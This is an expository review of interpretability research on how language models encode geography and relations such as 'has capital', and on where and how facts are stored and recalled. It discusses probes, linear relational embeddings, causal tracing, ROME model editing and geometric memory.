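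Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, also avoid fitting a probe. They take a few example places from opposite ends of a scale, subtract one group's vectors from the other's to get an axis, and rank all other places by how closely their vectors align with it. They report that this recovers meaningful geographic order from the commercial embedding models of companies such as OpenAI and Google, whose internal activations outsiders can't inspect. If each country's vector were perpendicular to all the others, every country outside the example groups would get the same score, so any order among them must come from similarities between the vectors.

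The similarities are loose, however. Chen and colleagues compared the distances between the activations for 100 countries with the real distances between the countries, and found an average rank correlation of about 0.2. At that level, the two measures agree on which of two countries is farther from a third about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Activations also reflect language, wealth, politics and much else, so a map can be at most one part of them.

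If this account is correct, the associations between place names themselves have the shape of a map, so the two possibilities in the title don't exclude each other. Whether a map that a model derives from word use also represents the world is a separate, philosophical question.

### Decodable information need not be used

A probe can find coordinates even in GloVe, a table of word vectors that cannot use them. Barenholtz found that a probe on Llama 2's starting vector for the last token of a place name, before any layer has processed it, scores 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. An activation can contain information because it was already in the word's starting vector, or because it correlates with something else that later layers need.

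Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some that individually track the locations of all types of places. These "space neurons" came from training on next-word prediction alone, so researchers' labels could not have shaped them. Gurnee and Tegmark call them very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features. They do show that some of the model's weights read from or write to the probe's directions. But if the probe's direction is a weighted sum of regional features, as the confound suggests, a neuron aligned with it could be responding to regions.

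They also set single neurons to zero while Llama 2 7B processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten passages for each neuron where the model's prediction of the next word worsened most. For one space neuron, most of the affected words were codes in the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. For the other, half were the word "Europe", as in a sentence calling Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. In that sentence, the model's loss rose by 1.97. If measured in nats, as is usual, this means the probability of the correct word fell to about a seventh of its previous value. The neurons thus contribute to predictions about geography, but the listed passages are not typical, and climate zones and continents are coarse categories that the model could predict without coordinates.

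Gurnee and Tegmark ran a more direct experiment, but only on a neuron for time. They held the neuron's activation at a series of values while the model completed sentences such as one stating that a song "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed with the value. They report no equivalent experiment for space, such as shifting a city's represented location north and checking how the model's answers about the city change.

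Chen and colleagues attempted something closer to that. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, then changed the city's activation at an earlier layer in the direction that most reduced the coordinate probe's error. This made the classifier more accurate, changes in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random noise had no effect. They also shifted the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

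The same method had very uneven effects on the word the model predicted after "is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550 cities. Eighty steps away from them reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so more precise location information could add little. But an activation can move away from the correct coordinates without limit, and a large enough push could take it outside the range that the later layers can handle, which would spoil any answer, geographical or not.

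Both of Chen and colleagues' tasks also require the model to give a city's country. If the probe's directions are sums of country features, pushing an activation along them changes those features, and so changes the country answer without a map. To test for a map, researchers could move a city's activation north or south within its country, then ask the model which of two towns is farther north or which has colder winters.

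## How is a relation such as "capital of" encoded?

To complete "The capital of Australia is", a model has to combine what it has computed about Australia with the relation in the prompt. It could not work out from latitude and longitude that the capital is Canberra rather than Sydney. Researchers have found matrices like Paccanaro and Hinton's in ordinary language models, although nobody trained the models to have them. These matrices work fairly well for some relations, including "has capital". Later experiments suggest that such a matrix mostly passes on information about the subject, and that a separate, simpler signal selects the relation.

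### Replacing the later layers with a matrix

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. In the prompt "The capital of France is", s is the activation for "France" after an early or middle layer, and o is the activation at the last position, "is", after the final layer. All the computation between them is treated as a function F, with o = F(s). The other words in the prompt stay fixed, so each relation has its own F.

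F runs through many layers of attention and MLPs and need not be anywhere near linear. But close to any one point, a smooth function is almost linear. If s₀ is the activation for France, then for any s near it

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J·(s − s₀).

J is the Jacobian of F at s₀, a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of o changes with the j-th number of s. In GPT-J, s and o have 4,096 numbers each, so J has about 16.8 million entries. Collecting the terms that do not contain s gives a matrix and an offset:

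F(s) ≈ J·s + b, with b = F(s₀) − J·s₀.

The activation for Kenya may be far from the one for France, so a Jacobian computed at France could be useless for Kenya. Hernandez and colleagues compute J and b for eight subjects of the same relation and average them. The averages, W and b, form the linear relational embedding (LRE):

LRE(s) = β·W·s + b.

The averaged Jacobian underestimates how much o changes from one subject to another, probably because transformers rescale their activations between steps. The constant β compensates for this. The underestimate is by a factor of about four for capitals, and Hernandez and colleagues use β = 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. They then decode the result as the model would decode o, by finding the token whose stored vector matches it best. The LRE's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which this token is also the model's own prediction.

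The test uses subjects that were not among the eight examples. W is calculated from the model's derivatives rather than fitted to known pairs, which a matrix of this size could store. When Hernandez and colleagues instead fitted a linear regression to eight examples, it was less faithful than the LRE.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have two numbers and that the later layers compute

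F(x, y) = (2y, x + 0.1y²).

Let the stored vectors be (0, 1) for Paris, (1, 0) for Tokyo and (−1, −1) for Nairobi. The model scores each capital by multiplying its stored vector by F's output, number by number, and adding the products. France has the activation (4, 1), which F turns into (2, 4.1). Paris scores 4.1, Tokyo 2 and Nairobi −6.1, so the model answers "Paris".

The first number of the output changes by 2 per unit of y and does not depend on x. The second changes by 1 per unit of x and by 0.2y per unit of y. Only this last derivative varies between countries. It is 0.2 for France, where y = 1, and 0.6 for Japan, where y = 3, with an average of 0.4. The offsets are (0, −0.1) for France and (0, −0.9) for Japan, which average to (0, −0.5). With β = 1, the LRE is therefore

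LRE(x, y) = (2y, x + 0.4y − 0.5).

| Country | Activation s | Model's output F(s) | LRE(s) | Top answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (4, 1) | (2, 4.1) | (2, 3.9) | Paris |
| Japan | (1, 3) | (6, 1.9) | (6, 1.7) | Tokyo |
| Kenya | (−3, −1) | (−2, −2.9) | (−2, −3.9) | Nairobi |

The averages did not include Kenya. The LRE's output for Kenya is off by a whole unit but still decodes to the right capital. It counts as faithful because faithfulness depends only on which token ranks highest.

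If the LRE describes what the model does, running it backwards should show how to change the answer. Hernandez and colleagues test this by picking a new answer o′ and adding

Δs = W⁻¹·(o′ − o)

to the subject's activation while the model is running. To make the model answer "Paris" for Kenya in the example, o′ is France's output (2, 4.1) and o is Kenya's (−2, −2.9), so the difference is (4, 7). Multiplying by the inverse of W gives Δs = (6.2, 2), which moves Kenya to (3.2, 1). F turns this into (2, 3.3), and the top answer is now Paris. In a real model, a full inverse would magnify the directions that W almost ignores, so Hernandez and colleagues invert only W's strongest components, which for capitals means 68 out of 4,096.

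### Which relations have a faithful map

Hernandez and colleagues collected over 10,000 facts covering 47 relations, some about the world and others about word forms, common sense and stereotypes. They tested only facts that the model got right. The table shows selected results for GPT-J. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction.

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
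|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective → comparative form | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country → largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country → capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country → language | 14 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Country → currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Landmark → continent | 5 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| City → country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark → country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Person → father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
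| Company → chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness averaged 0.59 and exceeded 0.6 for almost half of the relations. Setting β to zero leaves only the offset, which gives the same answer for every subject, and the average fell to 0.17. The high score for capitals, 0.88, is based on few countries. The dataset has 24, and eight are used for the estimate, so the score corresponds to about 14 of the remaining 16, averaged over 24 random choices of the eight.

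GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method scored above 6% on this relation. Hernandez and colleagues note that linear methods do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggest that such large sets of answers may not fit into a linear code at one layer. The number of answers cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear map from landmarks to five continents was much less faithful than the map from countries to 24 capitals.

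Some scores are also inflated because only the first token of an answer counts. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 of the 69 universities in the dataset begin with "University", and that the tested model gave that token for 54 of 91 people. Capitals rarely share a first token, so this hardly affects their scores.

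Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of components for each relation to get the best edit scores, so those scores are somewhat optimistic. The scores are close to those from replacing the subject's entire activation with another subject's, which is good evidence that the model relies on the directions the LRE picks out. But this doesn't show that an edit changes only the capital. In the two-dimensional example, the edit moves Kenya to (3.2, 1), close to France at (4, 1), and it would pass the same test even if it made the model treat Kenya as France in every respect.

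The LRE depends on facts about the subject that early layers have already added to the activation. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the same method to the subject's starting vector, before any layer had processed it, faithfulness was much lower. By the layer where the LRE reads it, the activation for Kenya already contains something about Nairobi, which W passes on to the output, so W probably doesn't store a list of countries and their capitals.

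Prompts designed to mislead the model also support this account. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a prompt that stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the same sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts covering various relations, the model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time.

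### One vector per relation, or one per answer

Adding a fixed vector fails in the two-dimensional example because F moves information from one coordinate to another, which addition can't do. Word vectors suggested this simpler account, in which the model gets from France to Paris by adding the same vector that gets it from Japan to Tokyo. The step from activation to output is (−2, 3.1) for France and (5, −1.1) for Japan, with an average of (1.5, 1). Adding the average to France's activation gives (5.5, 2), which decodes to Tokyo, and adding it to Japan's gives (2.5, 4), which decodes to Paris. In GPT-J, adding a fixed vector was also less faithful than the full LRE.

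Whether the matrix or the offset matters more depends on the relation. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested them separately on GPT-J, using a collection of analogies made for word vectors. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness, compared with 95% when combined with the offset. For the other relations, which include facts about the world, the matrix alone reached only 40% and the combination 61%. When they asked Llama 7B for the colours of things in other languages, the matrix alone scored 19%, a fixed vector alone 45%, and the combination 70%. A plural depends almost entirely on which word it comes from, whereas an offset can go a long way towards narrowing the answer to a colour.

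Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the LRE to find a direction for each answer, such as "located in France", instead of a map for the whole relation. They take the activations o for prompts with the answer "France", apply the inverse of the LRE, W⁻¹·(o − b), again with only the strongest components of W, and average the results. This average, scaled to length 1, is a linear relational concept. To classify a city, they compute such a direction for every country, project the city's activation onto each one, and pick the country with the largest projection.

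In Llama 2 7B, this method identified the right answer for 81% of new subjects, averaged over relations. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, reached 73% when trained on the same activations, and averaging the activations for each answer reached 70%. Chanin and colleagues also edited activations. For example, they subtracted the direction for "located in England" from the activation for London and added the direction for "located in France". The new answer became more probable than the old one in 78% of cases, compared with 69% when they used the classifier's directions. Hernandez and colleagues used a stricter criterion, which required the new answer to become the most probable of all. In GPT-J, the method's advantage was statistically significant for editing but not for classification.

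Such directions are features of the subject, and each answer needs its own, so they can't represent "has capital" as a relation. Chanin and colleagues exclude this relation from their tests because only one country has Paris as its capital, which leaves no second country to test the direction on. But one of their results suggests that the LRE behind the directions captures something general. Accuracy was 69% when they computed the LRE from a single example with a different answer, such as a Chinese city for the direction "located in France", and only 31% when the example had the same answer. They don't know why using the same answer works so much worse.

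### Maps that work for other relations

If an LRE encodes one particular relation, it should fail on subjects from another. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. For example, they applied the landmark-to-country map to foods and counted how often it gave the food's country of origin. They measured faithfulness against the true answer rather than the model's own.

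Most of Hernandez and colleagues' 47 relations have little in common, and each map worked mainly for its own relation, although several scores on other relations exceeded 0.7. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations that overlap by design. Their maps fell into groups whose members were largely interchangeable, but a map from one group usually failed completely on relations from another. The maps in one group take landmarks, languages and other subjects to countries. Those in another take occupations, university degrees and character traits to the gender that people associate with them, and all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation map even scored higher on character traits than the character-trait map did. The same kind of grouping appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

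Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties of a subject, such as its country or gender, and don't encode specific relations. The groups they found differed from the ones they had planned. The relations they had chosen to share the property of age turned out to have nothing in common, and those about gender split into two groups. But some groups result more from how the maps were scored than from shared meaning. The map from a word to its first letter also works for superlatives, probably because "brightest" starts with the same token as "bright". In another group, which includes the relations from microchips to their makers and from theorems to the mathematicians they are named after, a map that copies its input is enough.

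The grouping is weaker evidence against specific relations than it seems. A landmark or national dish is normally associated with one country, so a map that returned "the country this is associated with" would give the same answer for the Eiffel Tower as one that returned "the country this stands in". To distinguish the two, the test would need subjects that have different countries under different relations, such as people born in one country who are citizens of another. The group also contains only relations whose answer is a country. It includes the map from cities to countries but not the one from countries to capitals, so the result applies to "has capital" only by analogy.

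Christ and colleagues also showed that a set of maps needs very few parameters. Stored separately, 47 matrices have 47 × 4,096² entries, or about 788 million. Their alternative, a tensor network, first compresses s to a short vector. It mixes the numbers in this vector in a way that depends on another short vector, which represents the relation, and then expands the result to 4,096 numbers again. All relations share the same matrices and differ only in the relation vector. With 100 numbers for the subject, 8 for the relation and 100 for the answer, the total is

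4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 × 8 × 100 = 931,968.

Networks with under a million parameters were more faithful than the separate matrices, which averaged 0.41. The comparison was uneven, because the networks trained on the true answers while each matrix came from about eight examples. On facts left out of training, the networks averaged 0.42 over the 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer, so a good part of their success must be memorisation. Shared properties can't fully explain the compression, since it also worked on the original 47 relations, which overlap little. The compression does show that reading these relations takes a small part of the 4,096 dimensions, and that different relations can use the same part.

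If the relation vectors were laid out systematically, a trained network should also produce a working map for a relation it was not trained on. Christ and colleagues tested this by holding out 20 of the 79 relations. For 15 of the 20, the network's maps did better than always giving the most common answer, but they worked well only when the held-out relation was so similar to a training relation that the training relation's map would have worked just as well.

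In arithmetic, by contrast, a network trained on relations such as "plus 5" and "minus 7" averaged 0.96 when tested on other sums and differences. The numbers form an ordered series with many examples close together, so a network can work out "plus 6" from its neighbours. Relations such as "has capital" and "has currency" do not form such a series, at least not in a set of 79.

### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

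In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues asked why LREs work so well for capitals and so badly for fathers, and concluded that it depends mostly on what the subject's activation already contains. To measure this, they use the neutral prompt "France is known for", which doesn't mention capitals. They compute the model's Jacobians for several other countries under this prompt, apply them to the difference between France's activation and each of the others, and average the results. Decoding the average ranks all tokens by how strongly France promotes them in the output compared with other countries. They call this method an entity lens. They then find where the model's answer to the question about the capital, "Paris", falls in the ranking.

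In Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose training text is public, the typical capital came about seventh in this ranking and the typical currency about 31,000th. The LRE's faithfulness was 0.88 for capitals and 0.40 for currencies. Over 28 relations with named subjects, the rank correlation between the lens score and faithfulness was 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out each kind of subject in turn, so no single kind, such as people or countries, accounts for it. The more often the model mentioned an answer in free text it generated about the subject, the more often the lens placed that answer in the top five.

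The number of possible answers explains some of the exceptions. A map from landmarks to continents can succeed even when the lens doesn't rank the continent highly, because there are only five possible answers. The maps from people to their fathers or mothers have hundreds of possible answers, and they did even worse than the lens predicted.

The correlation is less secure than its size suggests. It was 0.42 until Rohweder and colleagues corrected the scoring of two relations about years. The tokeniser had split off a space, and both the model and the LRE were marked correct for predicting that space. The correction was justified, but because two relations can nearly halve the correlation, it needs testing on more than 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B, it was 0.34 with the original prompt and 0.66 when the prompt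 began with a line break. The lens also predicts which relations have faithful maps much better than it predicts which individual facts those maps get right. Within relations, the median correlation was 0.24.

In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, decoding the subject's activation directly, without a Jacobian, predicted faithfulness better than the lens did. This counts against the lens as a tool but supports the idea behind it, since the direct readout uses only the subject's activation. Training text probably shapes what that activation contains. In Olmo, a relation's faithfulness correlated with how many training documents contain its answers (0.57) and with how often its subjects and answers appear together (0.46).

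### What selects the capital

The subject's activation supplies the answer, but it can't determine which question the model is answering. Australia's activation, for example, presumably contains information about both Canberra and Sydney. Rohweder and colleagues therefore swapped parts between the LREs for "capital" and "largest city" to find which part distinguishes the two relations. They used 22 countries where the two cities differ and Olmo gets both right.

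The complete LRE for capitals produced 12 of the 22 capitals, and still produced 12 when its matrix was replaced with the one from the largest-city LRE. The LRE for largest cities dropped from 12 correct answers to 8 with the matrix for capitals. The offsets alone produced no capitals or largest cities. For these two relations, the matrix selects cities connected with the country, and the offset favors the capital or the largest city, presumably by raising the scores of all capitals or all large cities. A matrix from a prompt about currencies preserved only about half of the correct answers, so matrices are not interchangeable across all relations.

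This fits the idea that the maps extract broad properties, and extends it to capitals, which Christ and colleagues' groups did not cover. However, the test included only 22 countries, and even the unmodified LREs missed ten of them, sometimes giving a better-known city such as Geneva for Switzerland. The researchers had also chosen β after looking at some of the same countries. The results barely changed when they repeated the swap with 500 random sets of reference countries for the offset.

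An experiment on the prompt's last token gives stronger evidence that models represent the relation separately from the subject. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) added noise to the starting vectors of either the subject or the relation in a prompt, then restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. At the last token in Mistral 7B, activations in roughly layers 4 to 15 helped restore the relation but not the subject. From about layer 16 on, they carried both.

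Wang and colleagues then transplanted these activations. Suppose the model is answering a question about Kenya's currency, and its activations at the last position are replaced with those from a prompt about the capital of France. The model should now answer "Nairobi" if the activations contain only the relation, and "Paris" if they also contain the subject. When the researchers replaced the activations up to a layer between 9 and 17, the model gave the capital of the country in the question in 88.3% of cases and the capital of the country in the source prompt in 3.5%. When they continued into layers 18 to 32, the figures were 3.3% and 94.1%. Nine other relations, including currencies, languages and religions, followed the same pattern.

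A signal meaning "name the capital" can therefore exist in the model before it processes the subject, and the signal works for countries other than the one in the original prompt. This part of the claim that models encode relations is well supported. However, the transplant copies whole activations from many layers, so it does not show that the relation is a single direction. It also does not show how precise the signal is, since "name the largest city" would produce the same answer in most countries. The offset swap addresses the question of precision, but for only 22 countries.

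There is less evidence for the stronger claim that each relation has its own matrix that turns subjects into objects. The claim has some support for word forms, where the matrix accounts for nearly all of the change from subject to object. For facts about countries, related relations can share a matrix, and the offset does much to select between them. For people's fathers and companies' chief executives, the model often gives the right answer even though no linear map recovers it. Chanin and colleagues mention the possibility that attention itself stores some facts and adds the answer at the end of the prompt, in which case the answer would never appear in the subject's activation.

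## Where is a fact stored, and how is it looked up?

By a model's middle layers, the activation for "France" already contains something about Paris, and a separate signal at the end of the prompt selects the capital. Neither finding shows which weights hold the fact. In the GPT models studied most closely, MLPs in the early and middle layers supply most of the information about the subject, and attention in later layers usually picks out the answer. The weights may store facts as a list of separate pairs, such as France and Paris, or the facts may lie in the arrangement of the vectors.

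### Following "The capital of France is" through a model

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) form answers. The study used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. Applied to "The capital of France is", the results suggest three steps. Early layers add information about France to the activation at "France". Information that the prompt is about a capital reaches the last position, "is". Attention in later layers then takes "Paris" from the activation at "France" and adds it at "is".

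Only attention moves information between positions, so the researchers could test the order of these steps by blocking it. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the positions it can read from and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so nothing passes from that position. When the researchers stopped the last position from reading the subject over several middle or upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject does, even in prompts that name the subject first.

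To find out what the subject's activation contained, Geva and colleagues decoded it as if it were the model's final output and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They measured what share of these tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's starting vectors, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share in GPT-2 XL by about 88%. Setting attention outputs to zero instead reduced it by less than 30%.

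A word can occur near a name without stating a fact about it, so this measure counts associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The last step has to pick one item from this mixture. At the last position, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL added a vector whose top token was the model's answer for 68.2% of the prompts. At least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. When attention added the answer, that answer ranked on average only about 1,000th out of some 50,000 tokens in the subject's own activation, so attention was not simply copying the subject's strongest feature.

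Some attention heads seem to store facts themselves. Geva and colleagues multiplied each head's weights by the model's token vectors to see which output tokens it promotes for a given input token. Among the cases where attention supplied the answer, they found a head that linked the subject to the answer in this way 30.2% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. This method is approximate because real heads receive activations from earlier layers, not the original token vectors. But the result suggests that the weights for a fact can be in two places: the early MLPs that enrich the subject and the heads that read it.

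The balance between MLPs and attention may differ across model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models, but reports that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention.

### MLPs as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs store facts comes from an earlier paper by Geva and other colleagues, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Leaving out constants, an MLP computes

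MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)·v₁ + f(x·k₂)·v₂ + …

with one term for each neuron. The key k is the neuron's input weights, the value v is its output weights, and f is a function such as setting negative numbers to zero. If x matches a key, the MLP adds the corresponding value to the residual stream. The paper proposed that each key matches a pattern in the text and that its value promotes the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

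An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the activation has numbers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). If the activation has 4,096 numbers, each layer has 16,384 neurons, and each neuron holds one key-value pair. But a fact doesn't need its own neuron, because many neurons can each contribute part of the same value.

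Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore treated the MLP's whole second matrix as the memory, with the combined activity of all the neurons as the key. This is an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. Suppose France has the key (0.6, 0.8) and Japan the key (0.8, −0.6), which are perpendicular and have length 1. Let Paris be (1, 0) and Tokyo (0, 1). To store a pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key, and add the resulting tables for all pairs:

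W = Paris·Franceᵀ + Tokyo·Japanᵀ.

The rows of W are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying W by the key for France gives (0.36 + 0.64, 0.48 − 0.48) = (1, 0), which is Paris. Multiplying it by the key for Japan gives Tokyo, although neither key contains any information about capitals. If the two keys had a cosine similarity of 0.1, the key for France would return Paris plus a tenth of Tokyo, so the memory works best when keys are nearly perpendicular.

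### Causal tracing and editing

To find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues first used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Wang and colleagues later applied to relations. Meng's team added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which made the model less likely to predict "Seattle".

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs around that site recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

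They tested this with an edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which makes the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. The key k is the average neuron activity at the subject's last token over several short texts. The new value v comes from an optimisation that makes "Paris" likely while keeping the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" roughly the same. ROME then changes the matrix to

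Ŵ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − W·k) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C describes how other keys are distributed, as estimated from Wikipedia text, and shifts the change away from directions that are common among those keys. In the two-country example, C is the identity matrix, so it has no effect. Rome's vector is (−1, 0), so making France return Rome requires changing the output by (−2, 0). Multiplying this change by France's key gives a matrix with rows (−1.2, −1.6) and (0, 0). Adding that matrix to W makes France return Rome, while Japan still returns Tokyo.

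On a test set of 10,000 records, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that a single matrix can hold a new fact, but it is poor evidence about where the old one was stored, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded 99.6% of the time. Any linear map can serve as an associative memory, so ROME doesn't require a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, which has a different architecture.

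In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how much restoring the MLP outputs around each layer recovered the right answer. They then edited the fact at that layer and calculated

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability),

where both probabilities are for the false answer that the edit inserts. If edits work best where a fact is stored, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

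Part of the reason is that nearly all the edits worked. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But their success is also a problem for the idea that editing a fact shows where it is stored. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet edits inside that range still changed them. Hase and colleagues found the same mismatch with other editing methods, models and datasets.

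The way the residual stream works makes this mismatch less surprising. ROME looks for a value that makes the model output the new answer when one layer adds that value to the stream. The value can outweigh the old answer without changing the weights that produce it. Tracing restores activations, so it shows where information is present on its way to the output. A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, and in GPT-J nearly every layer could.

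### Associative and geometric memory

In the associative account, the facts are in the matrix and the vectors for entities are arbitrary labels. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a version in which the strength of each stored pair is the logarithm of the probability that one token follows the other. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast this with geometric memory, where the vectors themselves encode what goes with what. In the simplest versions, the score for entity v given entity u is

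associative: v·(W·u)

geometric: v·u.

Suppose the training text links Lyon to France and France to Paris, but never Lyon to Paris. In an associative memory, the three vectors are perpendicular, and the matrix W turns Lyon into France and France into Paris. Multiplying Lyon by W gives France, which is perpendicular to Paris, so the score for Paris is zero. Reaching Paris takes a second multiplication by W.

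A geometric memory could instead use the vectors Lyon = (0.9, 0.3), France = (1, 0) and Paris = (0.9, −0.3). Lyon and France score 0.9, as do France and Paris. Lyon and Paris score 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72, although no text links them. The model gets this indirect connection in a single step but loses precision, because 0.72 is hard to distinguish from the score of a fact it has seen. Like any measure of proximity, these scores also don't identify the relation.

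Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers and other neural networks to memorise which points in an artificial graph are linked, and the vectors they learned were geometric. This is puzzling because the same architectures could have stored the links associatively. When the researchers froze the vectors, training one intermediate layer was enough to fit the links. On the smallest graphs, the associative solution took two training steps, while the geometric one took about 100.

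For a much simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to the way training tends to favor the leading eigenvectors of the table of links. The same kind of pattern gives word vectors their map of places. The researchers leave open why full transformers do the same.

### Storing the answers in the subject's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) extends the geometric account to facts with labelled relations. In its construction, a subject's vector is the sum of its attributes' vectors, each in its own block of coordinates. A small MLP returns the block for the requested attribute.

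For example, let Canberra be (1, 1) and Sydney (1, −1). Australia's vector has a first block for its capital and a second for its largest city, which gives (1, 1, 1, −1). The relation is a number j, with 1 for "capital" and 2 for "largest city", and attention places it beside the country's vector. For each block ℓ, the MLP computes the penalty 2·|ℓ − j|, which is zero for the right block and at least 2 for any other. It then replaces each number a in the block with

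max(0, a − penalty) − max(0, −a − penalty).

With no penalty, this returns a. With a penalty of 2 or more, both terms are zero, because a is always 1 or −1. When the question is about the largest city, j is 2, so the first block returns zero and the second returns (1, −1), which is Sydney. The MLP contains nothing about Australia and would work for any country with a vector of this form.

Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the vector length that this method needs for N subjects and R relations:

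d = 6R·log N + 1.

Each answer has a code of 6·log₂N entries, all 1 or −1, and the extra number carries the relation. The dot product of a code with itself is 6·log₂N. The proof shows that codes exist for which the dot product of any two different codes is at most 4.5·log₂N, so the right answer always scores highest. Codes chosen at random can meet this condition.

For a million subjects and ten relations, log₂N is about 19.93 and

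d = 6 × 10 × 19.93 + 1 ≈ 1,197,

or 1,201 if each code is rounded up to 120 entries. Natural logarithms would give about 830, but codes that short are too short for the proof to guarantee that a suitable set exists.

The 4,096 numbers in a Llama 2 7B activation would be more than enough. Total storage is still large, because a million vectors of about 1,200 numbers each contain about 1.2 billion numbers, or 120 for each of the ten million facts. The MLP is narrower, since its width grows only with R·log N, whereas an MLP with a separate neuron for each pair of subject and relation would need ten million neurons. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches use a similar total number of parameters.

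### A frozen MLP with new facts

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained single-layer transformers to see what they learn, since a construction only shows what a transformer could do. They used 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, and assigned the answers at random so the models had no patterns to use. With trainable subject vectors, the models memorised all the facts with as few as 128 dimensions. With the vectors frozen at random values, they needed at least 512 for 16 relations. The theorem's formula gives 1,153 for this case, so training found a much more compact solution than the proof's.

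As the formula predicted, the number of dimensions needed for 95% accuracy with eight relations grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen vectors, it grew much faster, roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had a fixed width.

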